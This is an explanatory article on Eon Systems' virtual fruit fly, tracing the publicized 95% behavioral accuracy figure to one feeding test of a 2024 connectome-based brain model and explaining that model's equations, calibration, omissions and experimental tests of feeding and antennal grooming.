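# Eon Systems' simulated fruit fly and the claim of 95% behavioral accuracy

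## What was reported about Eon's simulated fruit fly?

In April 2026, news reports said that Eon Systems, a company in San Francisco, had simulated the brain of a fruit fly, and that the simulation copied the behavior of real flies with 95% accuracy. The reports said the company used electron-microscope data and AI algorithms to build it. The simulated brain had a virtual body, and a video of that body walking and eating had spread widely online in March.

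The 95% figure comes from one of the feeding experiments in an earlier study, *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (Shiu, Sterne and colleagues, 2024), which simulated a fly's brain without a body and tested it on feeding and antennal grooming. Alex Wissner-Gross, a co-founder of Eon, also attributed the figure to that model, which he called disembodied, in a post excerpted in Human Progress' *The First Multi-Behavior Brain Upload*. Eon's technical account of the virtual fly, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), gives no accuracy score for it, and as of early December 2026 the company appears to have published no later paper or data that would supply one. Eon did put code on GitHub, but according to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*, the code is for the brain model and is based on the 2024 paper.

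### The company and its video

Eon Systems says in *Brain emulation so humans can flourish in a world with superintelligence* that it aims to produce the world's largest connectome and most faithful brain emulation. A connectome is a map of all the neurons in a nervous system and the connections between them. *The State of Brain Emulation Report 2025 launched* defines a brain emulation as a computer model that aims to match a brain's biological parts and its internal chain of cause and effect at a chosen level of detail. After the fly, Eon wants to emulate a mouse, which has about 70 million neurons, and eventually a human.

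Michael Andregg, the chief executive, founded the company in 2024, according to The Org's directory entry *Michael Andregg*. His earlier ventures, listed in Founders Pledge's *Michael Andregg*, include Halcyon Molecular, which worked on reading genomes with electron microscopes, and Fathom Computing, which builds optical hardware for AI. Untapped Ventures, one of Eon's investors, has described a first funding round of $3.5 million led by the technology company Protocol Labs. Wissner-Gross, a computer scientist, is Eon's co-founder and founding advisor. Philip Shiu, the first author of the paper on the 2024 model, is now Eon's head of engineering. Eon credits the virtual fly to him and his colleagues Scott Harris, Aarav Sinha, Viktor Toth and Alexis Pomares.

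Wissner-Gross posted the video on X in early March 2026. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* describes a virtual fly on the left side of the video, walking around a sandpit looking for pieces of banana. On the right, a cloud of flickering dots in the shape of a fly's brain is captioned as a simultaneous brain emulation. The fly navigates by taste cues that the viewer cannot see. When virtual dust gathers on it, it stops to brush its antennae with its forelegs, then walks on to the food and eats. The demonstration shows no other behavior. Eon had also worked on escape from looming objects but had not yet built that behavior into the virtual body.

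A couple of days after the video, Andregg (2026) made a stronger claim in *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly*, calling the result a real uploaded animal with "91% behavior accuracy". He described no measurement behind the number. It equals the share of correct predictions that Shiu and colleagues reported in 2024 for the brain model alone, without a body, across all 164 predictions they could test. Two days later, on March 10, Eon published a far more modest technical account, which described the virtual fly as a work in progress that integrates brain and body models other groups had already published.

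Shiu was even more modest, telling the neuroscience magazine The Transmitter that the virtual fly is "not a full blown copy of a fly" and suggesting "digital twin" or "embodied model" instead (*'Digital sphinx' raises questions about connectome models*). Some supporters of brain emulation also objected to the publicity. Carboncopies' *The risk of "Science by Press Release" in the brain emulation community* (2026) called for the field to agree on success criteria and how to measure them before anyone announces an upload.

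### Neurons, synapses and the nerve cord

Judging these numbers requires knowing how neurons signal. A neuron is a cell that carries electrical signals. It has a small voltage across its outer membrane, which signals from other cells push up or down. If the voltage reaches a threshold, the neuron fires, sending a brief electrical pulse, called a spike, along its fiber to the far ends. A neuron's spikes are much alike, but their number and timing vary, so researchers usually express its activity as a firing rate, in spikes per second (hertz).

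A synapse is a contact where one neuron influences another. In the common, chemical kind, an arriving spike releases a neurotransmitter, a substance that changes the receiving cell's voltage. An excitatory signal brings that cell closer to firing, and an inhibitory signal makes it less likely to fire. A fly neuron may connect to hundreds of others and can make many synapses onto the same one, so it is hard to work out any one cell's effect by eye.

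In feeding, a chain of neurons connects taste to muscle. Sugar on the tip of the proboscis, the fly's feeding tube, excites sensory neurons, the cells that turn something in the outside world into spikes. These excite other neurons in the brain, which excite motor neurons, whose spikes make muscles contract. The motor neuron MN9 lifts the rostrum, the largest segment of the proboscis, as a hungry fly reaches for food. Bitter tastes inhibit this movement. The brain map that Shiu and colleagues used contains the whole chain from the taste neurons to MN9, which was one of their reasons for starting with feeding.

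Walking is different because the motor neurons of the legs are in the ventral nerve cord, not the head. *Distributed control circuits across a brain-and-cord connectome* (Bates, Phelps and colleagues, 2026) compares this cord to the spinal cord of vertebrates. More than a thousand descending neurons carry signals to it from the brain. *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* (Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier experiments on some of them, including DNa02, which turns a walking fly toward the side on which it is active, and the giant fiber, which triggers an escape take-off. Simulations of the cord's wiring have also identified a small circuit within it that generates the rhythm of walking.

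The map behind Eon's fly covers only the brain. A simulation built on it can make DNa02 fire, but it contains no neurons that could turn those spikes into steps. Andregg acknowledged in his announcement that Eon could not trace the motor neurons of the legs because nobody had scanned the body of the fly whose brain was mapped. Eon instead used controllers, programs that convert a simple command such as "turn left" into movements of the virtual joints.

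### How a brain becomes a wiring map

The map comes from FlyWire, a project that published the connectome of an adult female fruit fly's brain, which is about the size of a poppy seed, in October 2024. The project used electron-microscope images of more than 7,000 thin slices, according to Science News' *Scientists have traced all 54.5 million connections in a fruit fly's brain* (2024). It needed an electron microscope because an ordinary light microscope can't separate the finest branches of neurons or the synapses on them.

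A neuron that runs through the brain shows up in any one image only as a small outline. Machine-learning software lined up the images and followed each outline from slice to slice, which yields the cell's shape in three dimensions. The software made mistakes, and hundreds of people from more than 50 laboratories went through the reconstruction to correct them. The finished map holds 139,255 neurons, 54.5 million connections and 149.2 meters of wiring. (The brain model is slightly smaller: Shiu and colleagues simulated 127,400 neurons.)

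The images do not directly show whether a neuron excites or inhibits its partners. Another machine-learning program estimates which neurotransmitter each neuron releases from the appearance of its synapses, and modelers use that estimate to infer whether the neuron excites or inhibits. A wrong estimate can reverse a neuron's effect in the model. Minnick and colleagues, working with a different fly's connectome, found that the prediction gave the wrong transmitter for a pair of large cells called APL. As a result, the simulated APL cells excited the neurons that encode odors, whereas in a living fly they inhibit those neurons and keep their activity sparse.

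AI did play a part, but mostly in making the connectome. In *Could This AI-Simulated Brain Lead to Human Mind-Uploading?*, an April 2026 article for the technology site Gizmodo, Wright wrote that Eon had paired the connectome with an AI algorithm that matches the firing of real neurons. The 2024 brain model has no such algorithm. Shiu and colleagues did not train it on recordings or any other data; they applied one fixed set of rules to every neuron. Eon's virtual fly does use machine learning elsewhere, including in the controllers that move its legs.

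Even a perfect connectome would not contain everything needed to simulate a brain. It records which neurons connect, and through how many synapses, in one animal at one moment. It leaves out how easily each neuron fires, how strongly each synapse acts, and what the neurons were doing before the stimulus arrived. It also omits hormones and other substances that change how whole circuits respond, so a hungry fly and a full one may have much the same wiring but respond to sugar differently.

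Electrical synapses are also missing, which can stop a signal from passing between neurons. In a living fly, the giant fiber drives the motor neuron for the jump partly through these direct electrical contacts. Minnick and colleagues found only 13 chemical synapses between the two in their connectome, counting both sides of the body. In their simulation, the signal did not reach the motor neuron until they added a connection by hand to represent the electrical synapses.

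The standard cautionary example is the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has only 302 neurons. Biologists have long had its complete wiring diagram, yet attempts to reproduce its brain activity in a computer have failed. Davy Deng, an MIT doctoral student who works on digital models of small nervous systems, concludes in the McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?* that wiring alone does not contain enough information to simulate a brain. That may not be true for every purpose, since the fly model made many correct predictions from wiring and estimated transmitters. But anyone simulating a connectome must fill the gaps with assumptions, and only comparison with living animals can show whether those assumptions are good enough for the question being studied.

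### Three things "accuracy" could describe

That comparison can take at least three forms, and a percentage means little until one knows which of them produced it.

One way to check a simulation is to compare the activity of its neurons with that of the same neurons in a living fly, recorded with electrodes or with calcium imaging, in which active neurons glow more brightly. Shiu and colleagues made lenient checks of this kind. For example, their model predicted that two types of neuron, named Fudog and Zorro, respond when the fly tastes water, and imaging confirmed that they do. A strict test would compare how fast each neuron fires from moment to moment. The modelers expected to do badly on such a test, writing that "absolute firing rate predictions are unlikely to be accurate" given the model's assumptions. Wright's sentence about matching the firing of neurons with 95% accuracy is a claim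 of this strict kind, and the 2024 paper does not support it.

Another form measures whether a given stimulus triggers a given response, such as whether the fly extends its proboscis when it tastes sugar. Experimenters can also stimulate the fly artificially with optogenetics, a technique for switching chosen neurons on or off with light. They activate one type of neuron in a living fly and watch for a movement, then activate the same type in the model and check whether the right motor neuron fires. Each trial of the model gives a yes or a no, and the score is the share of these results that match the real flies. The 95% is a score of this kind for one movement, the lifting of the rostrum. It does not measure how fast the rostrum rises or how long it stays up. The model has no rostrum, and Shiu and colleagues had to assume that more firing in MN9 makes lifting more likely, because nobody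 knows the exact relation between the two.

The last form concerns how the whole animal moves over time, which is what most people probably picture when they read that a simulated fly copies real behavior with 95% accuracy. Testing it requires a simulated body. Researchers would film real flies in a similar arena and compare them with the virtual fly on paths, walking speeds, joint angles, and the length and order of bouts of walking, grooming and feeding. They would also have to decide how to combine these measurements into one number, and measure how closely two real flies agree with each other, since no simulation should have to match a fly better than another fly does.

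Success in one of these respects does not guarantee success in another. A model can correctly predict that sugar makes the proboscis extend but get the firing rates of the intervening neurons wrong. A virtual fly can also walk convincingly with little help from its brain. Eon's walking controllers had already learned to imitate real flies, so a lifelike gait is mainly evidence about the controllers. The Transmitter reported an extreme case, in which researchers at the University of Washington trained a system containing a simulated worm's nervous system to make a virtual fly's body walk.

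An emulation in the sense defined above aims to match what happens inside the brain, so the activity of the neurons matters most. Viewers of the March video can judge only how the body moves. Eon Systems writes that its controller can produce "recognizable behaviors", which is a judgment by eye, and reports no comparison with the movements of real flies.

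## How does the brain model turn a wiring map into activity?

The brain model is a network of simulated neurons that send spikes along the connections in the FlyWire map. Shiu and colleagues gave every neuron the same rules and constants, so neurons differ only in which partners they have, how many synapses they have with each, and whether they excite or inhibit them. No neuron fires until the experimenter stimulates some of them, such as those that taste sugar. Their spikes change the voltage of the neurons they contact, and some of those fire in turn. The experimenter counts the spikes of a neuron of interest, such as MN9.

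Each simulated neuron is a leaky integrate-and-fire neuron. It sums the inputs it receives (integrates), its voltage drifts back to a resting level when they stop (the leak), and it fires a spike when the voltage passes a threshold. The model includes only the neuron's voltage, a running total of its recent input and a short pause after each spike, and leaves out its shape and branches.

In the model, a connection's strength is proportional to its number of synapses. If neuron A makes 20 synapses onto neuron B and 10 onto neuron C, a spike from A moves B's voltage twice as far as C's. Each neuron either excites all the neurons it connects to or inhibits all of them. *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain* (Dorkenwald, Matsliah and colleagues, 2024), the main paper on the FlyWire connectome, supports the general idea that more synapses make a stronger connection, other things being equal.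 The modelers assume strict proportionality across the whole brain.

"Connection" here means all the synapses from one neuron onto another. The 54.5 million connections in news reports about the map are individual synapses. The SONATA extension's *Describing Brian 2 Models with SONATA*, which documents a file format for neural networks, uses the brain model as an example and lists 14,687,178 connections. Most of these must be very weak. In *Network Statistics of the Whole-Brain Connectome of Drosophila*, Lin, Yang and colleagues (2024) counted only about 2.6 million in an early version of the map after dropping every connection with fewer than five synapses. Analysts often apply such a cutoff because the software that finds synapses makes mistakes. The brain model evidently keeps the weak connections, but a false connection of one or two synapses does little harm because a single synapse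 barely changes the voltage.

### Why accounts disagree on the number of neurons

The brain model has 127,400 neurons, but other accounts give 125,000, 139,255 or 140,000. Most of the disagreement comes from differences between versions of the map. FlyWire's proofreaders corrected and added neurons for years, and the project occasionally froze a numbered version for researchers to use. Shiu and colleagues used version 630, from 2023. Dorkenwald and colleagues' October 2024 paper describes version 783, which has 139,255 neurons. Shiu and colleagues' paper came out in *Nature* on the same day as that one, so it is easy to mistake the newer count for the model's.

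Lin and colleagues report 127,978 neurons in the same 2023 version of the wiring map, 578 more than the brain model has. Shiu and colleagues do not explain this small difference. Most of the neurons still missing from the map in 2023 were photoreceptors, the light-sensing cells of the eyes, so their absence should matter little for experiments on taste and touch.

The other figures are rounded. The summary of the 2024 paper gives the model's size as "more than 125,000 neurons", and Wissner-Gross used the same words in the post that Human Progress excerpted. FlyWire rounds its finished map to 140,000 neurons on its website. Eon Systems describes the 2024 model as having "approximately 140,000 neurons", which is the size of the finished map and about 10% more than Shiu and colleagues simulated.

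### The equations

Two quantities describe a neuron at any moment. One is its voltage, v. The other, g, is the synaptic input still acting on it, which the model also expresses in millivolts. With time in milliseconds, they change as follows:

dv/dt = (g − (v + 52)) / 20

dg/dt = −g / 5

In the equation for v, the voltage moves toward −52 + g, covering about a twentieth of the remaining distance each millisecond. Without input, g is zero and the voltage returns to its resting value of −52 millivolts. Input changes g, which raises or lowers the voltage's target. In the equation for g, the input fades, so that only about 37% of it remains after 5 milliseconds.

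When a spike arrives through a connection of n synapses, g jumps:

g → g + 0.275n, if the sending neuron is excitatory

g → g − 0.275n, if it is inhibitory

If v rises above −45 millivolts, the neuron fires. The program then resets v to −52 millivolts and g to zero, which discards any leftover input, and holds v there for 2.2 milliseconds. The spike takes effect in the neuron's partners 1.8 milliseconds after it occurs.

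| Constant | Value | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Resting voltage | −52 mV | Level to which the voltage returns without input and after a spike |
| Threshold | −45 mV | Level above which the neuron fires |
| Membrane time constant | 20 ms | Sets how slowly the voltage follows its input |
| Synaptic decay time | 5 ms | Sets how long an input lasts |
| Delay | 1.8 ms | Time from a spike to its effect on the next neuron |
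| Refractory period | 2.2 ms | Pause after a spike, which keeps firing below about 455 Hz |
| Weight per synapse | 0.275 mV | Amount that each synapse adds to g or subtracts from it |

Shiu and colleagues took all but the last of these constants from earlier work. The resting voltage, the threshold and the electrical properties of the membrane come from *Ring Attractor Dynamics Emerge from a Spiking Model*, in which Kakaria and de Bivort (2017) simulated 60 neurons of the circuit that keeps track of a fly's heading. The membrane time constant is the product of the membrane's resistance (10 kilohm cm²) and capacitance (2 microfarads per cm²). Kakaria and de Bivort chose values typical of spiking neurons in general and noted that they agree with various measurements in flies. The values are reasonable for an average neuron, but nobody measured them in each of the 127,400 neurons or specifically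 in the feeding circuit.

### How much input makes a neuron fire

These equations determine how large an input a resting neuron needs. Let u be the height of the voltage above rest, so that u = v + 52 and the neuron fires when u exceeds 7 millivolts. Suppose that a single spike arrives through n synapses. It sets g to 0.275n, which then fades:

g(t) = 0.275n × e^(−t/5)

Putting this into the equation for the voltage gives du/dt = (g(t) − u) / 20. Starting from rest, the solution is

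u(t) = (0.275n / 3) × (e^(−t/20) − e^(−t/5))

The voltage climbs as long as g is larger than u, and stops when the two are equal. This happens when e^(0.15t) = 4, or about 9.2 milliseconds after the input arrives. By then g has faded to 4^(−4/3), or about 0.1575, of its starting value, and u has risen to meet it. The highest point is therefore

u_max ≈ 0.1575 × 0.275n ≈ 0.0433n millivolts

One synapse raises the voltage by at most about 0.0433 millivolts, less than a sixth of the nominal 0.275, because most of the input fades before the slow membrane can respond. A resting neuron's voltage must rise by 7 millivolts for it to fire, so it needs excitation from at least 162 synapses at the same moment (7 / 0.0433 ≈ 161.6). If 20 inhibitory synapses are also active at that moment, it needs 182.

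Few connections are that strong. Dorkenwald and colleagues found that connections typically have fewer than 10 synapses, and that only 15,837 in the whole brain have more than 100. Even after Lin and colleagues dropped the weakest connections, the average was about 12.6 synapses. At that strength, about 13 neurons would have to fire together to make a resting neuron fire. A single spike usually doesn't trigger another, and activity spreads only where many inputs converge on the same neuron.

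Repeated spikes can also push the voltage to the threshold, because a new input arrives before the voltage has returned to rest. When spikes come in at r per second through n synapses, the average value of g is 0.275n × r × 0.005, and the voltage settles around that far above rest. The average reaches the threshold of 7 millivolts above rest when n × r is about 5,090. That takes 51 synapses, or about four connections of average strength, at 100 spikes per second, and 26 synapses at 200 per second. Irregular timing can lower these numbers somewhat, since a chance cluster of spikes can push the voltage over the threshold even when the average stays below it.

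### Running an experiment

Each experiment on the brain model starts with no neurons firing. The program then sends artificial pulses to the chosen neurons at random times, at an average rate set by the experimenter. In the file-format documentation's example, each pulse has a weight of 68.75 millivolts, equal to 250 synapses, so one pulse is enough to make a resting neuron fire. The experimenter therefore sets the taste neurons' firing rate directly, and the model includes no sugar or taste receptors. For the sugar neurons, Shiu and colleagues used rates from 10 to 200 Hz and usually stimulated only those on the left side, where the taste-neuron map is more complete.

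The simulation runs in a free program called Brian2, which updates every neuron in small time steps (0.1 milliseconds in the documentation's example). Each run covers one second of the fly's time, and Shiu and colleagues averaged the firing rates over 30 runs with different random pulses. One run takes about five minutes on a single processor thread, which is about 300 times slower than real time but fast enough to repeat for hundreds of neurons.

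Activating a neuron and checking whether MN9 fires shows whether that neuron can drive the movement. To test whether the response to sugar depends on the neuron, the researchers silence it by removing all its output, then stimulate the sugar neurons as before and see whether MN9 fires less. Several neurons can carry the same signal in parallel, so a neuron that drives MN9 strongly when activated may make little difference when silenced.

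The simulation contains nearly the whole mapped brain, as the publicity said, but few of its neurons fired in the feeding experiment. Stimulating the sugar neurons at 10 Hz made only 45 neurons fire, and at 200 Hz the number rose to 455, less than 0.4% of the total.

### The one adjustable number

The weight per synapse, 0.275 millivolts, is the only constant that Shiu and colleagues set themselves. They chose it so that stimulating the sugar neurons at 100 Hz made MN9 fire at roughly 80% of its maximum rate. If the weight were much smaller, the signal would die out before reaching MN9. If it were much larger, activity would spread too easily, and MN9 would fire in response to neurons that do not move the rostrum in a living fly.

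The effect of this weight depends on its size relative to the 7 millivolts between rest and threshold, so doubling the weight is essentially the same as halving that gap. Shiu and colleagues therefore varied the weight to see how the model's predictions changed, and did not test other resting voltages or thresholds separately.

The connection strengths come from the synapse counts, and this one number scales them all together. It cannot strengthen one neuron's path to MN9 and weaken another's, so it could not have been used to correct individual mistakes. Setting it is not training, in which a program compares a network's output with a desired result and adjusts the strengths of the connections, usually thousands or millions of them, to reduce the error. Shiu and colleagues contrast this approach with a type of fly model in which researchers train a network on a task, citing an example with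 734 free parameters.

Still, Shiu and colleagues used the feeding circuit for calibration, and MN9 is also the neuron whose firing they compared with the behavior of real flies. The calibration partly built in the result that sugar activates MN9 at 100 Hz, so this result is weak evidence for the model. Correct predictions about which other neurons activate MN9 are better evidence, because the calibration did not specify them. Antennal grooming is a more independent test, because it uses a different circuit and they did not choose the weight to fit it.

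### Where machine learning comes in

Machine learning helped with three steps in producing the model's wiring, all finished before the simulation began. One neural network helped trace the neurons, and people worked for about 33 person-years to correct its output, according to Dorkenwald and colleagues. To check the quality, they had 826 neurons proofread again and compared the shapes before and after. The two versions agreed at 99.2% by volume, counting both missing and wrongly added pieces.

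Another network searched the images for synapses and marked the sending and receiving side of each. According to *The exponential distance rule-based network model predicts topology*, the network's developers put the accuracy of the resulting connections at about 95%, after excluding those with fewer than five synapses. This figure is unrelated to the 95% claimed for the fly's behavior.

The synapse counts are also incomplete. The network found about 130 million synapses, but for more than half of them the receiving side lies on a small fragment that nobody has attached to a neuron. Dorkenwald and colleagues expect this to hide few of the strong connections, though it lowers their counts. The proportion lost varies between brain regions, and the network also detects synapses less well in some cell types, especially sensory neurons. The calibration would compensate for a uniform loss by raising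 the weight per synapse, but it can't correct these differences, so some paths in the model are probably too weak compared with others.

The third network predicts neurotransmitters, which biologists had identified for only about 700 of some 7,000 cell types in the central brain. Eckstein, Bates and colleagues trained the network on synapses from neurons whose transmitter was already known (*Neurotransmitter classification from electron microscopy images at synaptic sites in Drosophila melanogaster*, 2024). It takes a cube of the image around a synapse, 640 nanometers wide, and predicts which of six transmitters the synapse uses: acetylcholine, glutamate, GABA, dopamine, serotonin or octopamine.

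The classifier predicted the correct transmitter for 87% of individual synapses in a test on 40,104 synapses from 185 neurons that it had not seen in training. Assigning each neuron the most common prediction among its synapses raised accuracy to 94% of neurons, because correct predictions usually outnumber scattered mistakes. Across the whole brain, the classifier predicted the correct transmitter for 91% of the cell types whose transmitter was known.

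The network did much worse on serotonin, which it identified correctly in 33% of known cell types. It also wrongly assigned serotonin to many sensory neurons that release acetylcholine. These errors matter less for the brain model, which uses only whether a neuron is excitatory or inhibitory. Shiu and colleagues counted a neuron as inhibitory if more than half of its synapses appeared to release GABA or glutamate, and as excitatory otherwise. A sensory neuron mislabeled as serotonergic is therefore still excitatory in the model, as it should be. The harmful errors are those that confuse acetylcholine with GABA or glutamate.

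Even a correctly identified transmitter does not always show whether a neuron excites or inhibits, because the effect also depends on the receiving cell's receptors. Glutamate can do either in flies, and about 24% of the neurons in the map appear to release it. Shiu and colleagues treated all of these neurons as inhibitory, in line with earlier experiments. When they made them excitatory instead, bitter taste no longer suppressed feeding in the model, although it does in real flies.

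### What the model leaves out

The lack of resting activity probably has the largest effect on how the circuits work. Many neurons in a living brain fire even at rest, but every neuron in the brain model is silent until it receives input. A silent neuron cannot fire less, so inhibition has an effect in the model only when something else is exciting the same neuron, as when the experimenter stimulates sugar and bitter neurons together.

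This rules out a common way for a brain to start an action. Suppose neuron B fires steadily, which keeps neuron C quiet. If neuron A inhibits B, C begins to fire. In the brain model, B was never active, so stimulating A does nothing to C. Shiu and colleagues suspect that this is why the model got at least one feeding neuron wrong. Resting activity is not hard to add in principle. Kakaria and de Bivort, for example, gave the inputs to their heading circuit random background firing of 5 Hz. But a whole-brain model would need a resting firing rate for each neuron, and the connectome does not contain those rates.

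Dopamine, serotonin and octopamine often act as neuromodulators, which change how strongly neurons respond, often for much longer than the few milliseconds of an ordinary synaptic signal. The model treats them as ordinary excitatory transmitters whose effect fades with the same 5-millisecond time constant as any other. A dopamine neuron in the model can therefore make its partners fire but cannot make a circuit more sensitive for minutes afterward.

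The model has no neuropeptides, which are small protein-like signaling molecules. The fly has about 53 neuropeptides and peptide hormones, according to Eckstein and colleagues, whose network predicts none of them. Some can drift beyond the synapse and act on cells that the releasing neuron does not touch, so a wiring map cannot show all their targets. Shiu and colleagues cite recordings from *C. elegans* in which wiring alone was a poor predictor of how activity spread from one neuron to others, partly because of such signals.

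The model also lacks electrical synapses (gap junctions) because the FlyWire images are not sharp enough to show them. Signals that depend on these synapses may not travel through the model.

A simulated neuron has no shape, so an input has the same effect wherever it lands. In a real neuron, a signal fades as it travels along the branches, so a distant synapse may count for less than a near one. Dorkenwald and colleagues add that parts of some large fly neurons work somewhat independently of each other. An extreme example may be CT1, a neuron in the visual system that receives input from 5,080 neurons and sends output to 6,399. The brain model treats such a neuron as a single unit that fires everywhere or not at all. It also has every neuron signal with spikes, although some fly neurons use gradual changes in voltage instead.

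In the model's equations, each inhibitory synapse subtracts exactly as much as an excitatory one would add. Dorkenwald and colleagues point to experiments in which an inhibitory synapse had ten times the conductance of an excitatory one, so it let through ten times as much current for the same driving voltage. In some fly neurons, inhibition also lets current leak out of the cell, which weakens excitatory inputs without subtracting a fixed amount. The model may therefore underestimate how well a few inhibitory neurons can block a signal.

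Finally, the simulated fly has no hunger or memory. Every run starts from the same resting state, and the strength of a connection never changes, so the model cannot learn or get used to a stimulus. Eon Systems says the model also largely lacks arousal, mating state and recent experience, all of which change a real fly's responses. Shiu and colleagues report that hunger acts mainly on the sugar-sensing neurons, so an experimenter might imitate part of its effect by stimulating them faster. The simulated fly would still not become hungry by itself or stop eating when full.

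These simplifications make exact firing rates unreliable, so Shiu and colleagues look for broad differences between conditions, such as whether adding a bitter taste makes MN9 fire less. They also check that a difference holds over a range of stimulation rates.

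## Which fly behaviors was the brain model tested on?

Shiu and colleagues tested the brain model on two behaviors: extending the proboscis toward food to start feeding, and grooming the antennae. Their paper does not test walking, steering, flight, courtship or learning.

The map contains the whole feeding circuit, but many other behaviors depend on descending neurons, which are incomplete in the map. The model's feeding results could also be compared with earlier findings. Other researchers had already identified the neurons in the map that detect sugar, water and bitter substances, and years of experiments on living flies had shown which other neurons take part in feeding.

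Antennal grooming also depends on descending neurons, so the simulation has to stop before any leg moves. The researchers used the firing of two types of descending neuron, aDN1 and aDN2, as the output because activating either type makes a living fly groom its antennae. Antennal grooming uses a separate circuit from feeding and is easy to recognize and count.

### How the tests worked

Most of the tests activate or silence one type of neuron at a time. A neuron is required for a behavior if silencing it makes the behavior weaker or less common. The simulations used a fairly generous definition for the response to sugar: a neuron counted as required if silencing it cut MN9's firing by at least 20% at just one of eight stimulation rates, from 50 to 120 Hz.

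For the optogenetic experiments, the researchers bred flies in which one type of neuron makes a light-sensitive protein. One such protein lets red light activate the neurons, and another lets green light silence them. The researchers fixed each fly to a glass slide with nail polish and watched whether it extended its proboscis. For the water tests, they kept the flies in a dry chamber for three hours to make them thirsty. They then touched water to each fly's proboscis three times and counted the flies that extended it at least once. Each group usually had 30 to 50 flies.

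These experiments show whether a neuron affects the behavior. To find out whether it normally responds to a taste, the researchers used calcium imaging. They held the fly's head still, applied sugar water, plain water or a bitter solution to the proboscis through a thin glass tube, and recorded the neuron's response.

### Sugar and water

Stimulating the model's sugar neurons made several proboscis motor neurons fire, including MN9 and MN11, both of which earlier recordings had shown respond to sugar in living flies. The fly has an MN9 on each side of its body. The calibration had largely guaranteed that MN9 would respond, but it did not determine which side would respond more. Sugar on one side of the simulated proboscis made the opposite MN9 fire more strongly. The New York Times (2024) described this as the simulated brain sending commands to bend the proboscis toward the sugar. Real flies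 do bend it toward food, but in the experiments Shiu and colleagues cite for this, the sugar was on the legs.

Earlier studies, including one led by Shiu, had found ten types of neuron that respond to sugar and make the proboscis extend when activated. The brain model correctly predicted that all ten respond to sugar. Sugar stimulation activates only a tiny share of the model's neurons, so it did not get these right by predicting a response almost everywhere. It also correctly predicted that eight of the ten drive MN9.

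The model did less well at predicting which of the ten neuron types a fly needs to respond to sugar. Silencing experiments had shown that five are required, and three of these met the 20% criterion in the model. Silencing a fourth in the model reduced MN9's firing by a smaller but statistically significant amount. Silencing any one neuron in the model usually had the largest effect when the sugar stimulation was weak, so whether a neuron counts as required depends partly on stimulus strength.

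All of those results from living flies predate the model. For water, the researchers made predictions and then ran new experiments. When they adjusted the stimulation in the model so that sugar and water each made MN9 fire at 40 Hz, sugar activated 377 neurons and water activated 391, with 250 in common. The new imaging of Fudog and Zorro, combined with earlier recordings, confirmed that five types of neuron predicted to respond to both tastes do so in living flies.

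The researchers then silenced 11 types of neuron in thirsty flies. The model had predicted that six of them were required for the response to water and that the other five were not.

| Prediction | Fewer flies extended the proboscis | No significant effect |
|---|---|---|
| Required for water | 5 types | 1 type (G2N-1) |
| Not required for water | 1 type (Usnea) | 4 types |

The predictions were right for nine of the 11 types. G2N-1 had responded only to sugar in earlier recordings, so it is not surprising that thirsty flies did not need it. This test is fairer than the one on the ten sugar types because it includes neurons that should have no effect, but it is small. Picking six of the 11 types at random would find at least five of the six that matter about 7% of the time.

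In the water simulations, stimulating the sugar and water neurons together made MN9 fire more, which suggested that sugar neurons might contribute to the response to plain water. Until then, researchers had implicated only the water neurons. When Shiu and colleagues silenced the sugar neurons, fewer flies extended the proboscis to water. Silencing the water neurons reduced consumption of a weak sugar solution, but this does not show that they help flies taste the sugar itself, because those neurons respond to that solution anyway.

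The activation screen, which covered 106 types of neuron and produced the 95% figure, was another test of feeding.

### Bitter taste and a new prediction

In the model, stimulating bitter neurons along with sugar neurons made MN9 fire less, as expected. Earlier imaging in living flies had shown that bitter taste inhibits the neurons that connect directly to the motor neurons, and the simulation reproduced this.

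A more impressive result concerns Ir94e neurons, a group of taste neurons named after a receptor they carry. They respond to low concentrations of salt and, in females, to contact with a male's genitals. Earlier work had suggested that they help attract flies to low salt, but nobody had described their effect on proboscis extension. The model predicted that they suppress it. It also predicted that strong bitter stimulation would stop MN9 from firing even when the sugar stimulation was strong, but that strong Ir94e stimulation would not.

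To test this, the researchers let flies drink their fill of water, then offered them sugar while activating either the bitter or the Ir94e neurons with red light. They used sucrose (table sugar) at 50 millimolar, or about 17 grams per liter, and at 1 molar, which is 20 times stronger. At 50 millimolar, activating either group of neurons made fewer flies extend the proboscis. At 1 molar, activating the bitter neurons still eliminated the response, but activating the Ir94e neurons did not. Each group had 26 to 32 flies.

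This is stronger evidence for the model than recovering the ten known sugar types, because earlier work on these neurons had suggested attraction. The model correctly predicted the direction of the effect and its rough strength relative to bitter taste. Walker, Peña-Garcia and Devineni (2025), in *Connectomic analysis of taste circuits in Drosophila*, now describe Ir94e neurons as suppressing feeding and promoting egg-laying, citing Shiu and colleagues among other work. However, this prediction, like the effect of bitter taste, disappears if the model treats glutamate as excitatory.

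Bitter and sugar also activated almost entirely different neurons. When bitter stimulation was just strong enough to nearly silence MN9, only two neurons responded to both tastes. This fits earlier imaging, in which none of nine types of sugar-responsive neuron responded to a bitter mixture.

### Antennal grooming

A fly senses movement of its antennae partly through Johnston's organ, a cluster of sensory neurons inside each antenna. These neurons excite two types of brain neuron, aBN1 and aBN2, which excite the descending neurons aDN1 and aDN2. Earlier experiments established this circuit by activating and silencing its neurons in living flies.

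Shiu and colleagues stimulated 147 neurons of Johnston's organ in the model, and all four of the known types fired. They then activated each of the 300 neurons that had fired most, one at a time, to see which could drive aDN1. Besides aDN1 itself, only aBN1, aDN2 and two others did, and the effect of those two was very weak. With Johnston's organ stimulated at 140 Hz, the only other neurons whose silencing cut aDN1's firing by more than 20% were aBN1, aDN2 and a descending neuron related to aBN2.

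A biologist who knew only which neurons start and end this circuit could therefore have used the model to find most of the important ones in between. But the circuit had been known for years, so this was a test of rediscovery.

The researchers also used the model to make a new prediction about two groups of Johnston's organ neurons, JO-CE and JO-F. Activating either group makes a fly groom its antennae. The model predicted that JO-CE would strongly excite aBN1 and JO-F would not, even though both connect directly to it, JO-CE through 103 synapses and JO-F through 78. Calcium imaging of aBN1, in at least five flies for each group, confirmed the prediction.

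JO-F neurons excite aBN1 directly, but they may fail to activate it because they also excite three neurons that appear to inhibit it. Silencing those three neurons in the model allowed JO-F neurons to activate aBN1. Shiu and colleagues had not yet tried silencing them in flies.

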